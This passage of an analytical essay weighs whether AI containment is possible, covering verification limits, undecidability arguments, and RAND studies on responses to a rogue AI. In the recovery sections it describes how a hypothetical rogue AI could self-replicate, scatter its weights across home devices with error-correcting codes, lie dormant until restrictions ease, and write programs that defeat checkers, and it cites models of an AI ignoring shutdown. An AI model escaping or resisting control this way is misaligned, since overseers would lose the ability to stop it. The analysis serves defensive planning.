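Memory faults are the clearest example of how hardware can break a guarantee proved about software. Most computers store each bit of working memory as a small electric charge. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of memory, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip their bits. Attackers have used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to alter data they had no permission to change. In Kaashoek and Zeldovich's model, memory changes only when something writes to it. An unverified program running on xv6 could therefore break the kernel's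 guarantees on a vulnerable chip, even though the theorem would still be true of the model.

Sinkclose, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2024, affects AMD processors going back to 2006. An attacker who already controls the operating system can use it to plant code in a processor mode more privileged than the operating system, where ordinary security software can't detect it. A proof about the operating system would not cover that code.

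Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked for such differences. They ran 77 tests on an emulator and two real processor designs, and found 35 disagreements with their model. Most were harmless, but the tests disproved their first model's assumption that changes to memory reach every core in the same order, so they had to change the model and redo proofs. The standard processor model also had a bug, which could let one core restore access to a piece of memory just after another had removed it. They found this bug because a proof failed, so verification can also improve the models it relies on.

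### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. His main reply is that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary programs, which is impossible in general. He also aims only to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, not to prove that a brain-like network will always behave well, which is a narrower goal than critics sometimes suppose.

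On physics, Omohundro points out that known laws describe everything that happens at everyday energies, and that a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, without friction. If x is its distance from rest and v its speed, its energy

E = ½mv<sup>2</sup> + ½kx<sup>2</sup>

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. One line of algebra covers the whole future.

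Omohundro would treat Rowhammer in a similar way. Chip makers' fixes have been makeshift, and attackers have found ways round them. A formal model of the memory chip that included its electrical behaviour might be used to identify every dangerous access pattern, and a compiler could then produce only programs that avoid those patterns.

This is a reasonable research goal, but it shifts trust to the chip's manufacture. How easily a memory cell leaks varies from chip to chip, so the proof would have to assume an engineering fact about how well the factory made this one. Springs are also a favourable example, because nobody knows of a quantity in a human body or mind that stays constant and measures harm.

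Dickson therefore has the better case wherever safety depends on what happens to bodies, minds or other people's machines. The same is true of the plan to put provably compliant chips in every dangerous device in the world, many of which are held by people who would like to cheat. Omohundro's case is stronger where people design both sides of a boundary and can say briefly what must not cross it. The xv6 result supports Omohundro because AI made an expensive kind of proof cheap well before reaching superintelligence, but it also supports Dickson because the agents were good at proofs and poor at choosing abstractions and specifications.

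Keepers can apply both lessons by verifying small components. A slow transmitter, for example, needs only a clock, a counter and a few rules, and its specification fits on a page. If its designers build it as a dedicated circuit without the kind of memory that leaks charge, Rowhammer attacks won't work on it, and inspectors can compare the finished device with the drawing in the proof.

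## Do the impossibility theorems show that containment must fail?

A verified transmitter limits what leaves a box without anyone having to predict what the AI inside will do. The best-known argument that containment is impossible, by Alfonseca and colleagues, is about prediction. It is based on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing's result is also a fixed limit, but it constrains the people trying to contain the AI.

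### From halting to harm

Turing's halting problem is to write a program Halt(T, I) that, for every program T and every input I, correctly determines in finite time whether T stops when it runs on I.

Suppose somebody has written Halt, a program that always correctly predicts whether a given program stops on a given input. They can then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of a program x and uses Halt to predict whether x stops when its input is its own text. Contrary loops forever if Halt predicts that x stops, and stops otherwise. When Contrary runs on its own text, it therefore loops if Halt predicts that it stops, and stops if Halt predicts that it loops. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable when no program can answer every case of it correctly.

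Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes the AI's program R and its input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks R if the answer is TRUE, and otherwise lets it run.

To show that nobody can write Harm, they describe a program HaltHarm(T, I). It runs T on I and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. The routine starts only if T stops. Running T harms nobody, because they treat it as a calculation isolated from the world. Therefore

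Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

Anyone who had Harm could use it to decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because anyone could learn Harm's answer by seeing whether Control blocked the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run, and that at least one thing it can do would harm people. They conclude that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

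Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from harm to any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof resembles the one for harm. Suppose a program that does nothing lacks the property, and a program q has it. For any T and I, we can build a program that silently runs T on I and then behaves like q. This program has the property exactly when T stops on I. If the do-nothing program has the property instead, the same argument works for the opposite property.

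*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that should stay within its refund limit. No analysis can correctly determine, for every possible agent, whether it will. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that properties of a program's text are different. A checker can easily find out whether a program contains a forbidden instruction, but not always whether the program will ever reach it.

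### "Every program" is a strong condition

The theorems rule out a method that works in all cases, but they don't make any particular case unsolvable, as *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes about limits of this kind. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the tiny programs that, for a given number of internal states, write the most symbols before stopping. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a machine-checked proof, although no single method can settle the question for every number of states.

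Developers also choose what they build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI meets a given standard. But they argue that developers can start with components that provably meet the standard and combine them only in ways that preserve this property, which still allows infinitely many designs.

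In their 2016 preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. In the version published in 2021, they limited this claim to "total" containment and accepted that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero.

A low error rate can be misleading, though. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reports a test on 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Watching each program for eight steps missed 30% of the violations among the longest programs, while watching for 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary software, but an AI trying to get out is an adversary and could write programs that perform the forbidden operation only after the monitoring ends.

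### Proofs, budgets and barriers

Keepers can refuse any program that lacks a proof of safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. This is consistent with the halting argument, because the checker never has to decide whether the programs it rejects are safe. The Linux kernel already applies a similar rule to small extension programs, accepting only those its verifier can show are safe.

The drawback is that the checker refuses some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that no improvement can eliminate these refusals. For any checker that never certifies a harmful program, one can write a program that searches for the checker's certificate that this same program is safe, and does something forbidden if it finds one. Certifying the program would make it harmful, so the checker never does. The program therefore searches forever without harming anyone, and is never admitted. It is only slightly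 longer than the checker. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) has a related result, that any fixed, reliable verifier fails to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough.

A strict checker may reject few simple programs that are in fact safe. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and methods that rely only on firm evidence settled the safety of 98.2% of them without error. Useful software is far longer, so this result is little guide to how much of an AI's work a strict checker would reject.

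Another option is to limit running time and memory. If a program may run for only a million steps, keepers can run it in isolation for a million steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle shows that they can't always find out much faster. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers well before the million steps are up is wrong about that program.

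Finite memory has the same drawback. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation on each input and therefore always halts, so its operators could in principle test every input. But there are 2<sup>16,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4816</sup>, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens at 16 bits each, which is too many to test. An agent that calls the network in a loop may also run forever unless its designers add a counter that stops it.

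Gumbau Mezquita objects that limits like these help with only one finite machine at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every rule that holds in all finite structures, and a self-modifying AI might turn into something nobody has checked. But keepers rarely need such a general procedure. An AI that rewrites itself on a computer with m bits of memory still moves only among the same 2<sup>m</sup> states. If the gate is a separate device that the AI can't alter, a proof about the gate remains valid after the rewrite.

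Keepers can also block effects without predicting behaviour. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output as it appears and replaces any that fails with a stock reply known to be acceptable. Containment verification proves properties of the software around an AI, so it doesn't require predictions about the AI either. Even HaltHarm is easy to contain this way. A guard can let T run indefinitely and stop the program if it reaches HarmHumans(), without having to determine whether T will halt.

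### A sandbox with no output line

A computer in a sealed room with no outgoing line is the simplest counterexample to the broad claim that containment is impossible. Keepers can run any program on it, including HaltHarm, and erase the machine afterwards. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because "has no effect outside the room" is true of every program run there, and the theorem concerns only properties that some programs lack. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on such a box in their own proof when they assume that running T in isolation harms nobody.

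None of this contradicts their theorem. They call a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". The sandbox meets the first condition but not the second, because it stops everything. This removes every benefit of running the AI, which was Chalmers's objection to leakproof systems. The sandbox's safety also depends on engineering, since a real room may have covert channels.

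Letting the AI send messages over a narrow line restores some of its benefit, and a cap on the line's speed holds no matter what the AI computes. But the halting problem returns if the keepers want to release all the harmless messages and no others. Suppose the AI sends out a program for someone else to run. The guard on the line sees only the program's text, and any harm happens later, on a machine the guard can't interrupt. To sort such messages without error, the guard would have to compute the function Harm.

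### Yampolskiy's and Haider's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2017 containment guidelines, argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Haider develops this argument in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* and defines complete control as predicting everything an AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Containment requires far less than that. Both papers combine theorems, analogies and judgements from experience, which deserve different weights.

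The theorems include those of Turing and Rice. Yampolskiy acknowledges that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Some safe designs may therefore have no proof of safety, but designers can choose one that does.

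Haider's argument from Löb's theorem is mistaken. Löb's theorem is that if a system S proves □A → A, where □A means "S can prove A", then S proves A. Haider lets A be "this AI is safe" and argues that S would prove A even if the AI were unsafe, so S can't reliably verify safety. But the theorem doesn't imply that S would prove □A → A for an unsafe AI. It does imply that a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, but such a system can still prove particular safety claims, such as that a counter never exceeds 1,000.

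The blanket claim does matter in another of Haider's examples, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 that acts only when it can prove the consequences are good. It plans to build a more powerful successor. If the successor reasons in the same system, Deep Thought 1.0 can't approve it in advance on the grounds that whatever it proves will be true. This is an obstacle for an AI that approves its own successors, but not for keepers who verify a fixed gate.

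Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. A person who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof seems roughly right about exact prediction, but keepers can limit behaviour without predicting it. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but knows it will be legal if the chess program rejects illegal moves.

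The analogies are weaker. Yampolskiy and Haider both compare Gödel's theorem with the order "Disobey!", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. The order shows that no agent, human or AI, can follow every possible instruction, but keepers can avoid giving it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a later argument by Yampolskiy that compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, but nobody has found a comparable law that forbids lasting safety.

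Yampolskiy's judgements from experience are the most troubling part of the case. Nobody has kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely. In Yampolskiy's view, permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have none for a century or more, and humanity might not survive the first failure. The record of flaws in sandboxes supports this view, though it is a stronger reason to distrust a barrier made of millions of lines of code than a transmitter with a one-page specification. Yampolskiy also claims that every security system eventually fails, and his answer to anyone whose system has not, "just wait longer", means that no observation could refute the claim.

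Yampolskiy also answers the objection that developers can choose a design that is easy to verify. He guesses that 1% of researchers work on safety, because about 100 of the 10,000 or more people at a leading machine-learning conference might attend its safety workshop. Even if these researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he argues, they have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance of an "arbitrary" one. But this argument uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, which concerns a method that must work for all programs. A carelessly built AI is still one program, and the people containing it can put it behind a carefully designed gate.

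Haider's remaining points concern an AI's values more than barriers. One is that philosophers have no agreed moral code to program into a machine, which is a problem for any filter that has to recognize harm but not for a cap on bits. Another draws on models in which an AI ignores a shutdown command because its reward function gives it too little reason to obey. This supports using barriers that work without the AI's cooperation. Haider proposes monitoring, human oversight and accepting a small error rate, rather than giving up.

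### Refusing the harmless or releasing the harmful

No general harm detector exists. If the people containing an AI have to judge its actions before the consequences appear, any rule they adopt will block some harmless actions or allow some harmful ones.

Suppose a contained AI writes control programs for a dam, and nobody can interrupt a program once it is running. The harmful act is opening the floodgate. Two checkers each run every program in isolation for up to 1,000 steps and reject it if it tries to open the gate. The permissive checker admits all the remaining programs, while the conservative checker admits only those that finished within the 1,000 steps or contain no instruction to open the gate.

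| Program | In fact | Conservative checker | Permissive checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts upward forever, with no instruction to open the gate | Harmless | Admits | Admits |
| Adds 2 and 2, and opens the gate if the answer is 5 | Harmless | Admits | Admits |
| Opens the gate at its third step | Harmful | Refuses | Refuses |
| Counts upward forever, and opens the gate if a number equals the next one | Harmless | **Refuses wrongly** | Admits |
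| Squares each number in turn, and opens the gate at step 1,001, when a square is no longer below a million | Harmful | Refuses | **Admits wrongly** |
| Looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the gate if it finds one | Unknown | Refuses | Admits |
| Runs a copy of the checker on itself, and opens the gate only if the answer is "admit" | Depends on the checker | **Refuses wrongly** | **Admits wrongly** |

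Pérez-Acle uses versions of the last three programs. The search for an even number tests Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, although no counterexample exists below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The self-checking program needs more than 1,000 steps to run its copy of the checker, so the conservative checker refuses it and the program does nothing. If the permissive checker is used instead, it admits the program, which then opens the gate.

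A checker that was better at proofs would admit the program that compares each number with the next, and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that the search never finds a counterexample. No improvement gets rid of the self-checking program, because the AI can always give it a copy of the new checker. The keepers have to choose which mistake to make, and at a dam a wrong refusal does much less harm than a flood. They can also reduce the number of wrong refusals that matter. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. If the dam needs only programs that set the gate to one of ten approved positions, the keepers can require the AI to send a single digit.

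## What would recovery cost if a rogue AI had already spread?

A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. If a gate mistakenly admits an AI that can copy itself to other computers, the damage may keep growing after the operators notice the mistake. By contrast, a gate that admits the wrong program at a dam causes one flood. Recovery from a rogue AI involves stopping the spread, removing every copy, and restoring the systems that the AI damaged or took over.

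All three get harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose copies double every hour. Defenders who need ten hours to notice and agree on a response face about 1,000 copies. Defenders who need twenty hours face about a million, unless the AI runs out of suitable computers first. Now suppose that a search finds each copy with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 1,000 is

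0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37,

and for 10,000 copies it is about one in 22,000. A single missed copy can start the spread again.

Recovery also depends on where the copies run. A company can cut the power to a copy in its own data center, but shutting down copies in forty countries requires the cooperation of forty governments, and removing them from home computers requires the help of millions of owners. If a computer that holds a copy also runs a service that people depend on, such as a hospital's records or a city's water pumps, switching it off harms people, and restoring it means rebuilding the service as well as cleaning the disk.

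### A nuclear pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three responses that the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide. It assumes the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the globe, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Radiation from each explosion knocks electrons out of atoms in the upper air, and the moving electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse induces a voltage in any conductor it reaches, with a higher voltage in longer wires. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which can destroy small components connected to it.

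A larger bomb would hardly help, because the peak field levels off at about this strength. A building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field tenfold, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to have substantial shielding of this kind. A Faraday cage built to contain an AI would also protect it from the pulse.

A warhead also has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up for its electromagnetic pulse to reach peak strength on the ground. The pulse then affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The detonations would have to come one after another, with gaps of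 unknown length, because each one disturbs the air that produces the next pulse.

Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out short of setting off a real pulse. The power grid is the most likely to fail because its long lines collect the most energy. Losing the grid would deprive the AI of electricity, but it would also stop water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment. An AI with shielded robots or backup copies might then recover faster than the people fighting it. The pulse would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

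Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. It makes most sense against a short list of known targets, such as a country's data centers, but defenders who have such a list can shut those buildings down with far less harm by cutting their power.

### Turning off the Internet

The purpose of a global Internet shutdown is to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and existing copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt a shutdown.

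One way to shut down the Internet would use the Border Gateway Protocol, through which networks share which addresses they can reach. A few very large companies, the Tier 1 providers, run the backbone that connects the other networks. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole Internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control almost all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. A capable AI could also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

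The domain name system is an easier target. It translates memorable names into the numerical addresses machines use. Twelve operators run the 13 root name servers at the top of the system. Nine of the operators have headquarters in the United States, and the others are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The operators maintain nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world. Other computers also store recent answers, so if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day.

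A rogue AI doesn't need domain names to reach other machines. An ordinary Internet address takes four bytes, so a list of a million machines fits in four megabytes. Shutting down the root servers would therefore disable the Internet for most people while leaving it usable for an AI that had saved such a list.

The third method is to disconnect equipment physically. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are in service or planned. Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to help, partly because large companies have private links and satellites would still work. But traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of it.

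Whether that is enough depends on what the AI is trying to send. Slowing a line from 1 Gbit/s to 1 Mbit/s increases the time needed to copy a compressed trillion-parameter model from 17 minutes to 11.6 days. A partial shutdown could therefore greatly slow copying over long distances, although the AI could still copy itself at full speed within a building or local network. The shutdown would do much less to prevent coordination, because text commands need very little capacity.

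Iran's Internet shutdown in 2026 affected some uses more than others. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), the country's Internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for most of the period. Over the same weeks, a measure of activity on Bitcoin, a digital currency whose transactions need very little data, rose from roughly 20% of its usual level to more than 75%. Satellites can also bypass a shutdown. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) quotes an Iranian deputy minister who said that if satellite Internet spread widely, the government would have to cut off electricity instead. Defenders fighting an AI with satellite links would also have to choose between cutting off electricity and leaving the AI connected.

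Even a perfect shutdown of the Internet would leave copies of the AI on the machines they had already reached, and people would have to organize the search for those copies offline.

### What Iran's blackout cost

Iran's internet shutdown is the best available evidence on what such a measure costs. It cut off about 90 million people for 88 days, from 28 February to 26 May. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide shutdown in recent history.

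Iran's communications minister said the country's internet blackout cost more than $35 million a day, according to the news channel Iran International, or about $3 billion over 88 days. Indirect losses are less certain. Iran International quotes Afshin Kolahi, of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, as saying that the daily total could reach $80 million. Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) cites Kolahi as putting direct losses at $30–40 million a day and indirect losses at twice as much, which would make the total $90–120 million. Both totals work out to roughly a dollar per Iranian per day.

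Estimates of the cost of internet shutdowns vary widely with the method. Context's *From Iran to Uganda internet shutdowns batter economies* quotes a calculation by Top10VPN, a website, that shutdowns cost Iran $214.7 million in 2025. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns*, an online tracker, puts the loss for all affected countries combined at $83 million over about the same period.

Damage also grows the longer a shutdown lasts. During an earlier blackout in January, the Iranian government said many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline, the broadcaster SBS reported. By day 73 of the longer blackout that followed, officials said a million jobs had been lost, according to Gulf News' *Internet blackout, sanctions and wartime disruption are crippling firms across sectors*, though war and sanctions were also destroying jobs. Service returned slowly. Just after the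 shutdown ended, the Associated Press reported that 86% of Iran's connectivity was back but only about 40% of its traffic, partly because the authorities kept many restrictions.

Iran produces roughly 0.3% of the world's economic output. Scaling up its $80–120 million a day in proportion gives $27–40 billion a day for the whole world, or $2–4 trillion over 88 days. This estimate is crude and probably too low. Iran kept a domestic network running, gave some officials and professions access to the global one, and could still trade with countries that were online. Nobody would have that help in a global shutdown, and richer economies depend more on the Internet than Iran's does.

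Monetary figures also leave out the worst harm. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) warns that shutdowns cut people off from essential services and can endanger their health and safety. Vermeer lists industrial controls, traffic control and public safety among the functions that depend on the Internet.

### Setting AI against AI

Vermeer's third option is to release another program to fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would need to break into new systems and change themselves fast enough to survive the AI's countermeasures. Ideally they would also have a built-in kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

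A "hunter/killer AI" would enter infected systems and delete the copies of the rogue AI it found. It would need to be as good at breaking into computers as its target, which Vermeer thinks plausible, since anyone who could build the rogue AI could presumably build a rival. Keeping the hunter under human control would be harder. Restrictions might make it lose to an unrestricted opponent, but removing them could create a second rogue AI. However, the hunter could run on whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered devices.

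Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative because nobody has built one. They also lack the advantage of a fixed limit. An electromagnetic pulse or a severed cable works on any AI that depends on the circuit or the cable, but these tools would have to outperform the rogue AI on every machine.

Both kinds of program would still harm people. Vermin that use up a computer's processing power also stop the computer's useful work, so a hospital's server could fail even if the AI had never spread to it.

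### Copies that wait

Removing the last copies may take the longest of the three tasks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats it as a separate stage that has to come before anyone lifts the emergency measures. If defenders reconnect the network while copies remain, they are roughly back where they started, except that the AI has learned from its failed attempt.

Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might prepare for this by splitting its weights among many phones and home computers and leaving behind a small program that reads the news. When reports suggest that governments are relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI and gives it a prompt the AI wrote in advance. Running a large model across scattered home devices would be extremely slow, but the AI could use them only for storage and then move to a data center.

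The pieces could be very small. A one-terabyte file divided among a million devices takes up one megabyte on each, less than many photographs. If each device held ten megabytes, the AI could use an error-correcting code, based on the same mathematics as Shamir's secret sharing, to make the file recoverable from any 100,000 of them. Wiping 90% of the devices would still leave enough to rebuild the file.

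Restoring a damaged system usually means loading an earlier copy of its data, and that copy may also contain the AI. Defenders can use a backup from before the attack, but they then lose everything recorded since, and they have to know when the attack began.

According to Gruetzemacher, the only certain method is to leave some of the emergency measures in place indefinitely. Governments might restore electricity but keep the networks off, then replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that anyone would do this unless the damage had nearly ended civilization. If the AI stayed quiet, people would be more tempted to reconnect, because nobody could tell whether it was still there.

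### Deciding without knowing who attacked

Each of these responses requires someone to recognize that a rogue AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND tabletop exercise that tested how people might handle that problem. Four groups, with 50 participants in all, each spent two hours playing the US president's senior security advisers. Seventeen participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

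The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the advisers learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

In the first half, the participants' choices depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. These choices were incompatible, so a government that guessed wrong might threaten a country whose help it needed. If China had launched the attack, the participants regarded it as an act of war and wanted to mobilize against further Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

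Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and planning to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

The participants also found that they had no list of which infrastructure to unplug first. They doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale, and they didn't know what harm a shutdown would cause. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to issue orders. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy suspicious machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

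In RAND's exercise, experienced people given two hours and no plan could not agree on whom to fight. The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether any response would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and no computer modelled the AI's reactions.

Uncertainty about the attacker also raises the price of acting. Suppose that a shutdown costs $3 trillion, that leaders see a 10% chance that a global rogue AI is real, and that the shutdown would stop it half the time. The shutdown is then worth its cost only if it would prevent damage of more than

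$3 trillion / (0.1 × 0.5) = $60 trillion,

about half of what the world produces in a year. Better evidence could lower that threshold a great deal. If leaders were 90% sure, the figure would fall to less than $7 trillion.

An earlier RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found that governments and companies had no shared way to recognize a loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, that governments track computing resources better and consider requiring companies to report incidents, and that developers rehearse how to raise an alarm. It also recommends that developers prepare quick, flexible containment measures, since measures may fail if an AI gains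 control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Governments have since adopted some of these measures. *The Future Society's AI Security Policy* says that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

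### Does prevention matter most?

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread globally, that countries should coordinate and plan before a crisis, and that preventing one should be the top priority because effective tools are lacking.

For the case Vermeer assumes, this is a reasonable conclusion. The pulse and the shutdown would do enormous harm, their success is doubtful, and neither reliably removes the AI. But the argument covers only three options, which Vermeer selected because one country could use them alone, quickly and everywhere. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as dividing up a network or cutting the power to a data center, but says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. The evidence therefore doesn't show that recovery is hopeless in general.

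A lack of good tools also doesn't show by itself where the next dollar should go. The expected loss is the probability of a crisis multiplied by the damage it does. If the probability is 1% and the damage is $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion, and halving either number cuts the expected loss by $50 billion. Vermeer doesn't compare the cost of prevention with the cost of better responses. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. The case for prevention is stronger where the damage would be permanent, as with human extinction, because no later effort could reverse it.

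Local responses would be enough in many less extreme cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that for an off switch to work, people must identify the danger in time, the dangerous activity must be confined to parts they can reach, and interrupting it must not create a greater hazard. An AI on a few known servers can meet all three. The off switch is less useful when the activity involves several systems and organizations, supports an essential service, or has produced something that other people or machines have already acted on.

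Gruetzemacher sorts the responses to a hostile AI into three classes.

| Class | Typical measures | Reach of the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying a defensive AI | At most a single data center |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Regional, national or wider |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Possibly billions of people, through lost food, water and medical care |

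Gruetzemacher's rule is to use a class of measures only when the AI threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. By that test, defenders should nearly always begin with local action. Recovery can still be long after local action, because an AI that one company shuts down within the hour may already have released malicious software that takes months to clean up.

The size of today's most capable models helps defenders. A one-terabyte model needs several of the largest AI chips just to hold its weights, so most working copies would have to run in data centers, where operators can cut the power. But a model with three billion parameters takes up only 1.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight and can run on a phone. Gruetzemacher expects a swarm of agents this small to be hard to eradicate, even if each is fairly unsophisticated, because they would be everywhere and could keep copying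 themselves.

Time matters as much as size. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a capable AI has escaped its developers' control but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. If its copies double every hour, defenders who act within three hours face at most eight copies, and a few phone calls to data centers might be enough. By the next day there could be millions, and Vermeer's worst case would have begun.

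## How would limits built in beforehand change the cost of recovery?

Engineers can make recovery easier by installing limits before a crisis. Some limits keep an AI's weights in one place or slow their escape. Others stop the chips that run stolen copies, or give defenders clean software and data to rebuild from. Some of these limits can also work against the people who installed them, because encryption and hardened machines protect whoever controls them.

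### One place to switch off

Removing every copy of an AI is much easier when defenders have a short list of places to look. If they have a 99.9% chance of removing each copy of the weights, they have a 99.7% chance of removing all the copies from three known sites, compared with 37% for 1,000 scattered copies.

Cutting the power stops a copy at once, because working memory loses its contents without electricity. Disks keep their contents, so the copy could start again when the power came back. To prevent this, keepers can store the weights on disk only in encrypted form and hold the key in a separate device. If they cut the power and destroy that device, nobody can use the encrypted weights, as long as the cipher is sound. The company would also lose its model, which might be worth billions of dollars, so it would be tempted to keep a spare key.

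The switch also has to cut off backup power. Large data centers have batteries and generators that keep the computers running when the grid fails, so cutting the cable from the power station might not shut them down for days. The keepers need a breaker between that backup power and the computers, and it has to open by hand because the AI might control the building's software.

Cutting the power locally is enough only if no other copy of the AI exists. Thiergart and colleagues name availability as one goal of their draft standard, and the usual way to keep a file available is to store a second copy elsewhere. The draft confines each weight enclave to a single building, but a company may have several enclaves. Cutting the power also can't undo what the AI has already done outside, such as planting a small program on someone else's server.

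Few companies could rely on one switch today, because a service with customers around the world usually runs its model in many data centers. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able to reach its highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add the parts that take longest to prepare, such as suitable buildings and chips, on short notice.

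### The race between escape and detection

An egress limit makes it easier to stop the model from spreading. Until a full copy of the weights gets out, defenders have only the original to deal with, so much depends on whether someone notices the transfer before it finishes.

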